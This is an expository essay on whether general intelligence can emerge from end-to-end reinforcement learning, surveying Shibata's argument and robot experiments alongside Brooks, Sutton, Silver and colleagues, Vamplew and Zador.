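# Can general intelligence emerge from end-to-end learning? The argument, the experiments and the objections

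## End-to-end learning and the division into modules

In end-to-end learning, one training process with one objective shapes everything between an artificial system's raw input and its final output. A robot that learns this way turns camera pixels into motor commands, and nobody designs or trains the stages in between separately. Engineers have more often divided such a job into modules, such as an object recogniser or a path planner, each with a designed role and fixed inputs and outputs.

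Some researchers tie this choice to the larger question of whether machines can acquire general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide and open-ended range of tasks as people do. Katsunari Shibata, a roboticist at Oita University in Japan, made the connection explicit in *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Shibata proposed that designers stop dividing intelligence into parts and leave its development, as far as possible, to one neural network that learns the whole process from sensors to motors by trial and error. Shibata's group had by then worked on the idea for about twenty years, mostly on small tasks, and had attracted little notice.

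### Two ways to catch a ball

Suppose a robot has to catch a ball. The traditional approach follows a scheme that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls See-Think-Act. One module finds the ball in the camera image. Another estimates the ball's speed and direction, and a third predicts the rest of its flight. A planner then chooses where to catch the ball and works out a path for the hand, and a controller drives the motors so that the hand follows it.

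*Catch the Ball* (2020) describes a real system of this kind, an arm on a mobile base. A Kalman filter, a standard way of combining noisy measurements with a model of motion, keeps a running estimate of the ball's position and velocity. The model of motion accounts for gravity and air drag. Each new measurement slightly changes the predicted flight, so the planner has to replan very quickly, typically within 20 milliseconds. The catching robot in *CushionCatch* (2024) follows much the same sequence of steps. Even the choice of where to meet the ball follows a hand-written rule. According to *Catch, Throw, Repeat* (2026), which reviews earlier catching and juggling robots, designers often choose the point where the predicted flight crosses a preset plane, or have the robot search its reachable space for the best point.

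A chain like this is easy to inspect. If the hand arrives late, an engineer can check whether the prediction was wrong or the motors were slow. Problems tend to occur in the connections between modules. The filter passes on only position and velocity, so later modules can't use anything else the camera saw. An equation with only gravity and drag also has no term for spin, so it will mispredict the path of a curving ball until somebody notices and adds the term.

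In the end-to-end version, a single network receives the pixels and puts out motor commands, many times a second, and earns a reward when it catches the ball. No part of it has the job of predicting the flight. If prediction helps with catching, then something that works like prediction may form inside the network during training. (Shibata's group tried a task of this sort, with a moving object that sometimes vanished from view.)

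Here, "end-to-end" means that a system learns the whole route from input to output. *Catch the Ball* also uses learning, but only inside its low-level controller, and some of the networks called "end-to-end" in the juggling literature only predict the flight.

Real robots mix the two designs to varying degrees. Gammelli and colleagues describe a clear shift towards end-to-end learning, which they attribute to large datasets, better simulators and more computing power. Engineers often add hand-built modules back as safety layers or fallbacks around the learned part. Gammelli and colleagues also insist that an end-to-end robot must still somehow perceive, decide and act, even if no engineer can tell where one function ends and the next begins.

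### How a network learns from its errors

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves the outputs by changing the weights.

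The usual method is gradient descent. A program runs the network on some input and measures how bad the output was as a single number, the error. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this, often millions of times. Backpropagation makes this practical by finding the direction of change for every weight in one backward sweep. It starts at the output and goes back one layer at a time, working out how much each unit contributed to the error from the contributions of the units it feeds into.

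The two catching robots differ in which parts can learn from a missed catch. When the modules are built separately, a miss changes nothing in the ball detector unless an engineer changes it. In a single network, training uses the error to adjust even the weights next to the camera, so the early layers come to respond to whatever in the image matters for catching.

The output of a plain layered network depends only on its present input. One photograph of a ball shows where it is but not how fast it is going, so a network that has to catch the ball needs some trace of earlier images. A recurrent network keeps such a trace by feeding some of its earlier activity back in with each new input. To train it, a program treats successive moments as extra layers and sends the error back through them, so a mistake now can adjust the connections that determined what the network retained a second ago.

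### Reward, value and the temporal-difference error

Gradient descent needs an error, but for catching a ball nobody can say what the right motor command was at each instant. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the learner, usually called the agent, try actions and receive a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The agent has to discover which actions bring more reward in the long run. This is difficult partly because rewards come late. The agent is rewarded for the catch, well after the step to the left that made it possible.

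The standard remedy is to learn values. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much less. After each step the agent has a new piece of evidence about the value it assigned a moment earlier, and the temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures the mismatch:

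TD error = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the current situation)

The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated and negative when they turn out worse. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, illustrates this with a drive home from work. Each minute counts as a reward of −1, since the driver wants to save time, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On leaving the office, the driver expects to need 30 minutes, a value of −30. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects to need another 35. The TD error is −5 + (−35) − (−30) = −10, so the trip looks ten minutes longer than first expected. If the driver corrects by half the error, the estimate for leaving the office goes from −30 to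 −35. The driver can make this correction in the car park, before getting home.

When a neural network produces the value estimates, the TD error can serve as the error in gradient descent. The training signal then comes from the agent's own experience, so no teacher has to supply correct actions.

Shibata's experiments use two well-known algorithms of this family, sometimes in combination. Q-learning estimates a value for each action in each situation, and adjusts it towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chooses at random so that it keeps learning about the others.

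An actor-critic method trains a critic, which estimates values, alongside an actor, which chooses actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a pole-balancing system from 1983. The TD error corrects the critic's estimate and adjusts the actor, making an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

### Two older problems

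Shibata blames the division into modules for the frame problem and the symbol grounding problem, which philosophers and AI researchers had long been discussing.

The frame problem began as a puzzle about logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with one rule for painting an object, which changes its colour, and another for moving it, which changes its position. If somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it, the program cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because its rules leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Specifying everything that each action leaves unchanged would take almost M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties. Logicians have more or less solved this version. The wider version, which interested philosophers, is about relevance. A robot that lifts a cup out of a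 cupboard should update its record of where the cup and any spoon in it are, but not its record of the room temperature. The difficulty is how to select which of its countless stored facts to reconsider, since what is relevant depends on the robot's goal. Shibata uses the term more loosely, for the problems that arise when designers decide in advance what information will pass between modules. The encyclopedia notes that one can argue the frame problem arises in neural networks too.

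The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols get their meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more symbols, and the learner never reaches anything a symbol is about. A program that only rearranges symbols by rule is in the same position, and its symbols mean something only to the people who read them. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) holds that designing a symbol system from the top down and putting it into a robot inevitably leads to this problem, which fits Shibata's complaint about separating symbols from the processing of sensory patterns. Harnad proposed a hybrid system with no independent symbolic module, in which basic symbols name categories that the system picks out from its sensory input. He saw neural networks as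 a natural candidate for learning those categories.

### What emerges and what people put in

An emergent function here is an ability, such as memory or prediction, that nobody built in or explicitly trained, and that appears because it helps to earn reward. Shibata prefers the word "function" to "representation" because what forms includes the processing as well as its result. He also cautions that one cannot clearly locate such a function inside the network. "Prediction" is a label that helps human observers understand what the network as a whole does.

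But designers still contribute everything that is fixed before learning begins: the reward, the sensors, the set of actions, the structure of the network, and the training tasks and data. This contribution never falls to zero, and it can be easy to miss when it looks like a training detail. *Catch It! Learning to Catch in Flight with Mobile Dexterous Hands* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to teach a mobile arm with a fingered hand to catch objects. The researchers considered training everything from scratch too inefficient, so they first trained the base and arm to track and reach the object, then trained the hand while fine-tuning the rest. The robot learned its movements, but the order of training reflected the researchers' idea of how catching divides into parts.

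The word "general" can describe a method or an agent. A general method is one learning procedure that works on many tasks. Q-learning is an example, because it can train one network to catch balls and another to push boxes, though neither network can do the other's task. A general agent is a single trained system that handles many tasks, including some it never trained on. A general method may be a good way to get a general agent, but its success on many tasks, with a separate network trained for each, does not show that anyone has built one.

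The claim that general intelligence can emerge from end-to-end learning is similarly ambiguous. The weakest reading, the possibility claim, is that this can happen in principle. One clear example would prove it, but repeated failures would not conclusively refute it, because a larger network or longer training might still succeed.

The practical claim is that end-to-end learning will produce general intelligence with data and computing power that people can obtain. Testing it requires measuring how many trials a skill takes, how fast that number grows as tasks get harder, and how much of what a network learned on one task carries over to the next. The practical claim could easily be false even if the possibility claim is true, because learning might require more trials than anyone could run.

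The necessity claim is that people can reach general intelligence only by letting it emerge, not by designing its parts. Even impressive success with end-to-end learning does little to support this, because another route might also have worked. To support it, someone would need to show why designed systems must fail, or at least point to a long record of them failing at the same point for the same reason. One generally intelligent machine built from designed modules would refute it.

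## The argument that general competence must emerge

Shibata's case for end-to-end learning starts from a limit on what designers can know. As a list of premises, the argument that Shibata made in 2017 runs like this:

1. Anyone who builds a module must first decide what goes into it and what comes out.
2. To decide this well, the builder has to understand the whole system, because what one part should pass on depends on what the other parts need.
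3. People lack that understanding. The brain works in parallel on an enormous scale, while conscious thought is sequential and resembles language, so people cannot fully grasp by reflection how their own intelligence works.
4. Designers therefore impose a simple frame in advance and separate symbols from sensory patterns, which leads to the frame problem and the symbol grounding problem.
5. A neural network can adjust a large parallel process as a whole, to improve one measure of success.
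6. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, whose answers could constrain what the network learns.
7. Designers should therefore leave the development of functions to learning as far as possible.

Shibata finds hidden modules even in ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers usually give the agent a "state space", a set of situations that another program has extracted from the sensor data, and an "action space", a set of moves that another program turns into motor commands. The agent learns only how to map states to actions. Recognition systems usually start from a fixed list of categories, though nobody could list in advance everything a person can see in a picture. Control systems usually start from a reference trajectory, a planned path for the hand to follow, and Shibata knows of no evidence that the brain explicitly produces one. Shibata and Goto (2017), in *Significance of Function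 Emergence Approach based on End-to-end Reinforcement Learning*, hold that introducing deep learning is not enough while the system remains divided into functional modules.

### Higher functions, and functions as labels

A designer can make a reasonable start on recognition and control, since a recognition module, for example, takes an image and returns a category. It is harder to specify the inputs and outputs of what Shibata calls higher functions, such as thinking. A thinking module might receive sentences, images or goals, and its output is also unclear. Shibata believes that this difficulty has held back research on higher functions, and that end-to-end learning helps most here because designers don't have to specify what goes into and out of each module.

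The same vagueness causes trouble for the learner's side, though. A designer who cannot say what goes into thinking and what comes out will also struggle to build a task that rewards it, or to tell whether it has emerged. (By Shibata's own account, it had not emerged by 2017.)

Shibata's view that functions are only labels comes from the premise about consciousness. People make sense of a parallel process by naming parts of it, such as "memory" or "attention", and these names suit sequential, verbal thought. Designers who then build one module for each name are assuming that the machine should be divided the way their vocabulary is.

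This is a fair warning, but some labels do refer to real parts. In people and other primates, one area of the cortex responds selectively to faces. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) notes that patients who lose this area have lasting trouble processing faces. Shibata accepts that different brain areas may handle symbols and patterns, and insists only that they belong to one closely connected network. The brain is therefore poor evidence against specialised parts, and better evidence that they can exist without anyone having designed the connections between them.

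### How far the premises reach

The claim that a module needs fixed inputs and outputs is true of the filter in the ball-catching arm. But an engineer can also divide a system into two networks joined by a channel of, say, 200 numbers and train both together, so that training determines what the numbers represent. Designers therefore have a range of options between the two extremes that Shibata contrasts.

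An engineer also doesn't always need to understand the whole system before specifying its parts. It didn't take a theory of intelligence to see that a robot arm catching a ball could use the ball's position and velocity, and an engineer who chooses badly can change the interface and try again. The premise is more convincing when the range of tasks is wide. If a robot has to cope with whatever people cope with, engineers can't work out what its vision module should report from a finite list of tasks, and any fixed summary will leave out something that a later task needs.

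The step about consciousness is weaker. Neuroscientists can study brains through measurements and simulations, as meteorologists study the weather, without relying on introspection. A sequential description of a parallel process is also possible, since an ordinary processor can simulate a parallel network one multiplication at a time. The obstacle is the amount of detail. Shibata is probably right that people cannot *completely* understand the brain through consciousness, but a working design may need much less than complete understanding, and it need not copy the brain.

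A trained network still has to solve the old problem of picking out what is relevant, though nobody has to write the rule for it. Harnad proposed solving the other old problem, grounding, by attaching symbols to learned sensory categories. His proposal suggests that the problem comes from cutting symbols off from the senses, which a system made of separate parts could also avoid.

The premises about learning are sound if "optimise" means "improve". But gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, as two small problems in a later section show. Learning from reward needs no teacher, but a person still decides what to reward. Shibata also cites image and speech recognition, where deep networks had outperformed systems with hand-designed stages. Those networks learned from examples that people had labelled or transcribed, so their success is good evidence for training one network end to end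 but hardly any evidence that a reward can replace the teacher.

Even if every premise were true, the fact that people cannot specify general competence would not show that a feasible learner will find it. Someone who has forgotten a safe's combination cannot specify it, but that is no reason to expect a machine that turns the dial at random to find it in a reasonable time. Whether a learner succeeds depends on whether partial successes earn any reward, whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and how many trials there is time for. The premises don't address these conditions, so the evidence on them has to come from experiments.

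Advice to leave things to learning "as far as possible" is also weaker than a claim that they "must" be left to learning. The advice can be good even if a great deal of design turns out to be unavoidable. The necessity claim requires the strongest version of the premise about understanding, that no set of modules can work unless the designer understands the whole. It also requires ruling out alternatives that are neither hand-designed intelligence nor end-to-end reinforcement learning. For example, a network could learn from labelled examples or by predicting its next input, or a program could search for a good way to divide a system into modules. Shibata's wording varies in strength, from an "essential key" in one place to an "important key" in another.

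### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, had made a similar complaint about modules some thirty years earlier but drawn a different conclusion. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes how robot builders usually divide the problem into sensing, mapping, planning, task execution and motor control. They have to build a version of every piece before the robot can run at all. If they later improve one piece, they must either keep its interfaces the same or change the neighbouring pieces too.

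Brooks divided the problem by behaviour instead. The lowest level of competence is to avoid contact with objects. The next is to wander without hitting things, then to explore by heading for distant places that look reachable, then to build maps and plan routes, and so on up to reasoning about how objects behave. An engineer builds a complete control system for the lowest level, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it afterwards. The next layer can read data from the layer below and replace some of that layer's signals, while the lower layer keeps running as before. If the upper layer fails to respond in time, the robot still avoids obstacles.

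Each layer consists of small, simple machines that send one another messages, with no central control and no shared memory. The layer for avoiding obstacles treats every point that the sonar detects as a repelling force, which weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to a pull in the desired direction and steers along the result. The robot wandered around laboratories and computer rooms this way, but map-building in the office areas was still only planned.

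Brooks held a view of labels something like Shibata's. He thought that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be in the eye of the observer. But a person wrote each layer of this robot, including the rule for the repelling forces, and nothing in it was learned. So one can reject the usual functional modules and still design everything. Even if Shibata's first four premises are correct, they allow at least two approaches, learning the whole system or designing it by hand.

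The layered design also has an interface problem, because whoever adds a layer must know which signals below to replace, and this presumably gets harder as the layers accumulate. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks went further and argued that a robot of simple intelligence does better to use the world as its own model than to build an internal one. That works for avoiding a chair, but it is less clear how it extends to concepts, because someone who has a concept can recognise a property that several objects share and can wonder whether an absent object has it too. Shibata's hope that higher functions would emerge partly answers this, since a recurrent network can form whatever internal traces are useful.

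### The Bitter Lesson and a better one

Sutton (2019) also makes a historical case for learning in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, and this always helps in the short term. In the long run progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation for search and learning. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while research projects usually proceed as if the amount available were fixed.

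Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that people should build in "only the meta-methods" that can find and capture such complexity.

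Sutton's argument is close to Shibata's premise that people do not understand the whole, but it is stronger because it rests on a track record instead of a theory of consciousness. However, that record supports a different claim. Sutton grants that learning played no big role in the 1997 chess program, so its victory is evidence for computation rather than emergence. None of his four examples runs from sensors to motors. The long record of designed systems losing gives the necessity claim some support, but only as a generalisation from past cases, each in a single narrow field.

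Sutton's example from vision includes an exception. He writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small detector at every position in an image, so that the network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Six days later, in *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argued that people designed convolution into the network because they knew that objects can appear anywhere in the frame, and that making a network learn this too would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

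Brooks argues that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which people now put into the network's structure, the training regime and the labels on the data. He calls ignoring this "sleight of hand". He gives the example of a vision network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and see them as red in almost any light, but the network lacked this colour constancy. Brooks sees little difference between building it in and creating a huge training set to teach it. He also wants to count all the data, money and power these systems use. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

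The accounting is right, and it applies to every experiment in the chapters ahead. But some human contributions are much more widely useful than others. Convolution, once added, helps with every object in every picture, whereas a rule about the colour of stop signs helps only with stop signs. Sutton's lesson holds if the contributions that last are few and widely useful, but not if each new ability needs new human design. Brooks's worry that rising costs would make the approach unsustainable has held up less well, since companies went on to train far larger and far more capable networks.

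### Reward is enough

Two years later, Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went beyond the historical pattern. They proposed in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To do well, a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to cache them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. One simple goal in a complicated world calls for perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters. Even an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might study tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company.

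The proposal makes two claims, one much stronger than the other. The hypothesis is about what reward-maximising behaviour would have to include, and it leaves open how to build an agent that behaves this way. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that successfully maximises reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". If an environment requires memory for high reward, then an agent that earns high reward there has memory, more or less by definition. According to TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and its proponents repeatedly assert consistency instead of giving specific evidence.

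The other claim is a conjecture that powerful agents which learn by trial and error will acquire general intelligence in a rich environment. In an AIhub interview, Sutton was asked whether the idea was that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent, and he replied that this was "not unfair". This conjecture could turn out to be false. Like Shibata's argument, it also needs a reason to think that a learner will find what a task demands. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their evidence comes mainly from agents that play games, which a later section examines.

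They also give designers a larger role than Shibata does. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so it needs some knowledge from the start. In animals this knowledge comes from evolution, and in artificial agents, they write, "by design". They also allow an agent to maximise reward indirectly, through subgoals such as learning a model of the world and planning with it, so someone who accepts their argument could still build a robot out of modules.

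Another line of criticism concerns the idea of a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising one number could produce knowledge, imitation and a basic form of language. They deny that one number can stand for everything an agent has to care about. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot can drive in three ways, scored out of 10 for speed and for safety:

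| Way of driving | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the reckless way scores 10*w*, the timid way scores 10(1 − *w*), and the balanced way always scores 4. One of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot drive in the balanced way, even if its owner would accept nothing else. A designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which would select the balanced way, but the designer would have to know beforehand that this is the right trade-off. In general, no single number can represent a strict priority, such as putting safety first whatever the gain in speed.

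Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that has seen only one combined number has no information to help it adapt if its goals change. An agent that records speed and safety separately can learn about both and switch quickly. They also find the pebble example alarming because it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

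These points count against treating the reward as a trivial ingredient, but not against emergence itself, since an agent with several rewards still learns. Vamplew and colleagues point out that even if some single reward would produce squirrel-like behaviour, people may not be able to write it down. Calling the reward "survival" gives an engineer very little guidance. This is a difficulty for Shibata's argument, because people who do not understand intelligence well enough to design modules may not understand it well enough to design the reward either.

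Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis more broadly, denying that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception or language. Another natural comparison is with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reinforcement. Silver and colleagues answer that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' animals, can build and use internal states. The same defence applies to Shibata's recurrent networks.

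### What animals know at birth

All these arguments use animals and people as the existing examples of intelligence. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, objects that animals do not learn most of their abilities. A spider can hunt from birth and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Evolution favors such innate abilities because a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will, other things being equal, outcompete a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Learning is useful when conditions change too fast for evolution, as when a fruit-eating animal is born with a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are.

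The genome is too small, however, to specify every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so specifying them all would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters and can hold roughly a gigabyte, which is hundreds of thousands of times too little. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and infers that the genome encodes compact rules for wiring. The rules provide a scaffold that makes later learning fast. Young rats, for instance, form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make such maps is innate, and the rats learn the details of each map from experience.

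If this is right, a largely unstructured network that learns everything from reward is a poor model of how any known animal became intelligent. Zador's remark that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning is now out of date because of language models, but the point about animals does not depend on it.

Defenders of emergence can fairly reply that the scaffold itself evolved, through variation and selection, without an engineer. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and Zador likewise calls evolution a kind of reinforcement algorithm operating over generations. Zador describes two nested loops, an outer one in which evolution shapes the wiring rules and an inner one in which each animal learns. Training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do. This weakens Brooks's complaint that networks need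 vast numbers of examples where a person needs a handful, because the person starts with what evolution has already produced.

The answer is good support for the idea that general intelligence can arise without a designer, but it gives up several things that Shibata's argument depends on. Evolution changed the genome and kept the animals that reproduced. It did not send errors back through a network from motors to sensors, so its success does not show that gradient descent on one network would succeed. It also took, by Zador's estimate, quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Zador allows that an artificial search may be much faster, but the practical claim depends on its being fast enough, and somebody has to show that it is.

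Evolution, the outer loop, also produced the rewards. Vamplew and colleagues observe that evolution selected only for reproduction, yet the animals it produced have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company, and that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait. In a robot, a person chooses the reward, the body and the structure of the network. A researcher who wants to skip evolution's long search has to supply some substitute for what it produced, such as convolution, which was partly inspired by the visual cortex.

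## Shibata's experiments: what emerged in small tasks

Shibata's group began with simulations in the mid-1990s and later moved to real robots. *Learning of Active Perception Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Shibata, Nishino and Okabe, 1996) describes one of the earliest experiments, in which a network received its input only from a movable visual sensor. Its reward depended on whether it classified a pattern correctly. The network learned both to move the sensor to a useful spot and to classify what was there. Its recognition rate was higher than in a comparison run where the sensor stayed at its starting position.

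A year later the group dropped image processing. Shibata and Okabe (1997), in *Reinforcement learning when visual sensory signals are directly given as inputs*, connected the visual sensor directly to the network. Each visual cell covered only a small part of the scene, and the network combined these local signals into a smooth estimate of value. Its hidden layer, the units between input and output, came to represent space and used more of that representation for regions that seemed important for the task. When Shibata and Okabe changed how the agent moved, the network formed a different representation of the same surroundings. This supports Shibata's complaint about fixed interfaces, because a vision module with a fixed output would have produced the same output for both ways of moving.

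The group called the approach "direct-vision-based reinforcement learning". By 2001, in *Direct-Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning Using a Layered Neural Network*, Shibata, Okabe and Ito were applying it to the whole process from sensors to motors. They used it on one simulated robot that needed stereo vision and another that had to avoid an obstacle.

### The eleven functions

In the 2017 paper, Shibata lists eleven functions that the group had seen emerge. Plain layered networks produced the "static" ones, which depend only on the present input. The "dynamic" ones, which unfold over time, needed recurrent networks.

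| Function | Network | What the network learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Layered | Push a box or approach another robot, using camera pixels |
| Colour constancy | Layered | Move an object to the place that matches its colour, despite a coloured filter |
| Sensor motion | Layered | Point a sensor where a pattern is easier to recognise |
| Hand-eye coordination and reaching | Layered | Bring a hand to a target |
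| Knowledge transfer | Layered | Do a familiar task with a new pairing of sensor and motor |
| Memory | Recurrent | Use information from an earlier stage of a task |
| Selective attention | Recurrent | Classify whichever part of a pattern an earlier image indicated |
| Prediction | Recurrent | Catch a moving object that sometimes vanishes |
| Exploration | Recurrent | Search for an ambiguous or invisible goal |
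| Communication | Mostly recurrent | Exchange signals that help agents earn reward |
| Explanation of brain activity | Both | Solve tasks like those that researchers had given to monkeys |

The last entry covers models of the brain rather than new abilities of a robot. In one study, the group trained a network to reach with an arm whose length varied, and compared its hidden units with brain activity in monkeys that used a tool to get food. In another, the group tried to explain why certain monkey neurons responded only in trials that brought no reward. That leaves at most ten abilities on the list, and several of them overlap. Catching a vanished object, for example, takes both memory and prediction.

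### Catching an object that vanishes

The capture task is the group's fullest example of a single network doing work that an engineer would normally divide among modules. *Emergence of Prediction by Reinforcement Learning Using a Recurrent Neural Network* describes an earlier version in which the object could disappear and then bounce off a wall while invisible. The network learned to detect the relevant parts of the object's velocity before the object vanished, and passed this information among some of its hidden units while the object was invisible. The agent then caught the object at a suitable place and time, allowing for the bounce.

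Shibata and Goto (2013), in *Emergence of flexible prediction-based discrete decision making and continuous motion generation*, made the task harder by letting the object change direction while it was invisible. The object's starting position, speed and initial direction, and the region where it was invisible, varied randomly between episodes. The network received 832 visual signals, 656 for the object and 176 for the agent. At each step the agent chose between two actions, "move" and "capture". If it chose to move, two further outputs set a continuous motion in the plane. The learning rule, Actor-Q, used Q-learning to choose the action and an actor to set the motion. The agent earned its reward by capturing the object.

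Shibata compares this with the usual engineering solution, which takes much the same steps as the modular ball-catching arm, from estimating the object's motion to following a planned path. Somebody has to realise beforehand that each step is necessary. The learning agent started without any method of prediction, and nothing in its design indicated that the task needed one.

After training, the agent moved to the very front of its range and waited. When the object came close, the agent moved backward with it and then caught it. Moving with the object presumably helped by reducing their relative speed, which made the timing of the catch less critical. The agent still acted appropriately when the object suddenly disappeared or reappeared.

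The agent also learned to allow for the chance that the object would turn. It waited near the centre of the field, at about y = 1.5, where it could react to a turn in either direction. In one sample episode the object changed course unexpectedly, and the agent still caught it, a little later than in a similar episode without the change. If an engineer wrote a program that computed one interception point from the last known velocity, they would have to account for turns separately to get the same behaviour. The network learned to allow for turns from experience, along with where to stand and when to grab.

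These turns were surprising within an episode, but the object had also changed direction during training, so the agent was coping with a familiar kind of uncertainty. In the 2017 paper, Shibata illustrates the result with four sample episodes but reports neither a catch rate nor a test of the engineered solution on the same task. The result therefore shows that the network could do the task without the engineer's steps, but not whether it did better than the engineered solution would have.

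The visual input was also simpler than a camera's. The object and the agent had separate sets of signals, so the network didn't have to work out which part of a picture was the object and which was its own body. Shibata and Goto think that designs like Brooks's layered robot lack the agent's ability to change direction promptly, and that this ability is a key to solving the frame problem "fundamentally". The task gives limited support for these claims, because the agent had only one object to watch and didn't have to choose from countless facts.

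### Learning on real robots

The group's work with real robots started with a small mobile robot that had to reach a black cylinder, using a simple visual sensor that produced a single line of 64 signals. *Direct-vision-based reinforcement learning in a real mobile robot* (Iida, Sugisaka and Shibata, 2003) reports that such a robot learned from scratch to reach a target. However, the visual signals arrived late, and the researchers noticed the delay and corrected for it by training the motor outputs with the critic's estimate from two time steps ahead.

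The researchers then fitted a tiny camera that supplied 1,536 signals. According to Shibata's summary of the research grant, the robot needed hardly any more trials than before, despite having 24 times as many inputs. This is encouraging for the practical claim, since learning would quickly become impossible if the number of trials grew in step with the number of pixels. But the extra pixels made the picture more detailed without making the task any harder. Shibata acknowledges that simply keeping the middle of the dark patch in the centre of the image and driving forward would also have worked.

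Box pushing was meant to rule out such a simple solution. Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, had to approach a long box that lay on its side in a way that made pushing possible, then keep the box balanced as it pushed. In *Acquisition of box pushing by direct-vision-based reinforcement learning*, Shibata and Iida (2003) gave a layered network 1,536 camera signals and four infrared signals, with no image processing and no control method. The network set the speeds of the two wheels.

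After several thousand trials, the robot could approach the box and push it. Its approach depended on which way the box was pointing, even when the middle of the box was at the same place in the image, so it was doing more than steering towards a dark patch. Shibata had expected it to come in at right angles to the long side. Instead, it took a path that accounted for how the box slid, and earned its reward sooner than it would have on the expected path. Learning found a solution that the designer had not thought of, as Shibata argues it should. The case is stronger because the robot was physical, so nobody had written the friction between box and floor into a simulator.

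According to the published abstract, the robot had no information about the task and received a reward only when it was pushing the box. Shibata's grant summary adds that it received a punishment when it lost sight of the box. This punishment is a useful hint, because keeping the box in view solves part of the problem of approaching it, and the robot gets feedback long before its first successful push. The network still had to discover how to push.

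In 2008 the group used a more lifelike setting. An AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learned from camera images to walk up to another AIBO, which stood still, and "kiss" it. Shibata describes the method as a Deep Q-Network, a later name for a deep network that estimates the value of each action. The network did not use convolution. In *Autonomous, Harmonious and Purposive Acquisition of Various Functions of Robots* (2006), Shibata is cautious about how well learning worked in such surroundings. A real robot learned to reach an object "in some degree" in a space with various objects and colourful leaflets. The paper does not qualify its box-pushing result in this way.

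### Colour constancy and reaching

In Brooks's example, the network that misread the stop sign lacked colour constancy. Shibata and Kurizaki (2012), in *Emergence of color constancy illusion through reinforcement learning with a neural network*, tried to produce it from reward alone. They trained a network to move a coloured object to a goal whose location depended on the object's colour. A translucent filter covered half of the field, and its colour and angle changed randomly between episodes. To get the reward reliably, the network had to respond to the object's own colour regardless of the filter.

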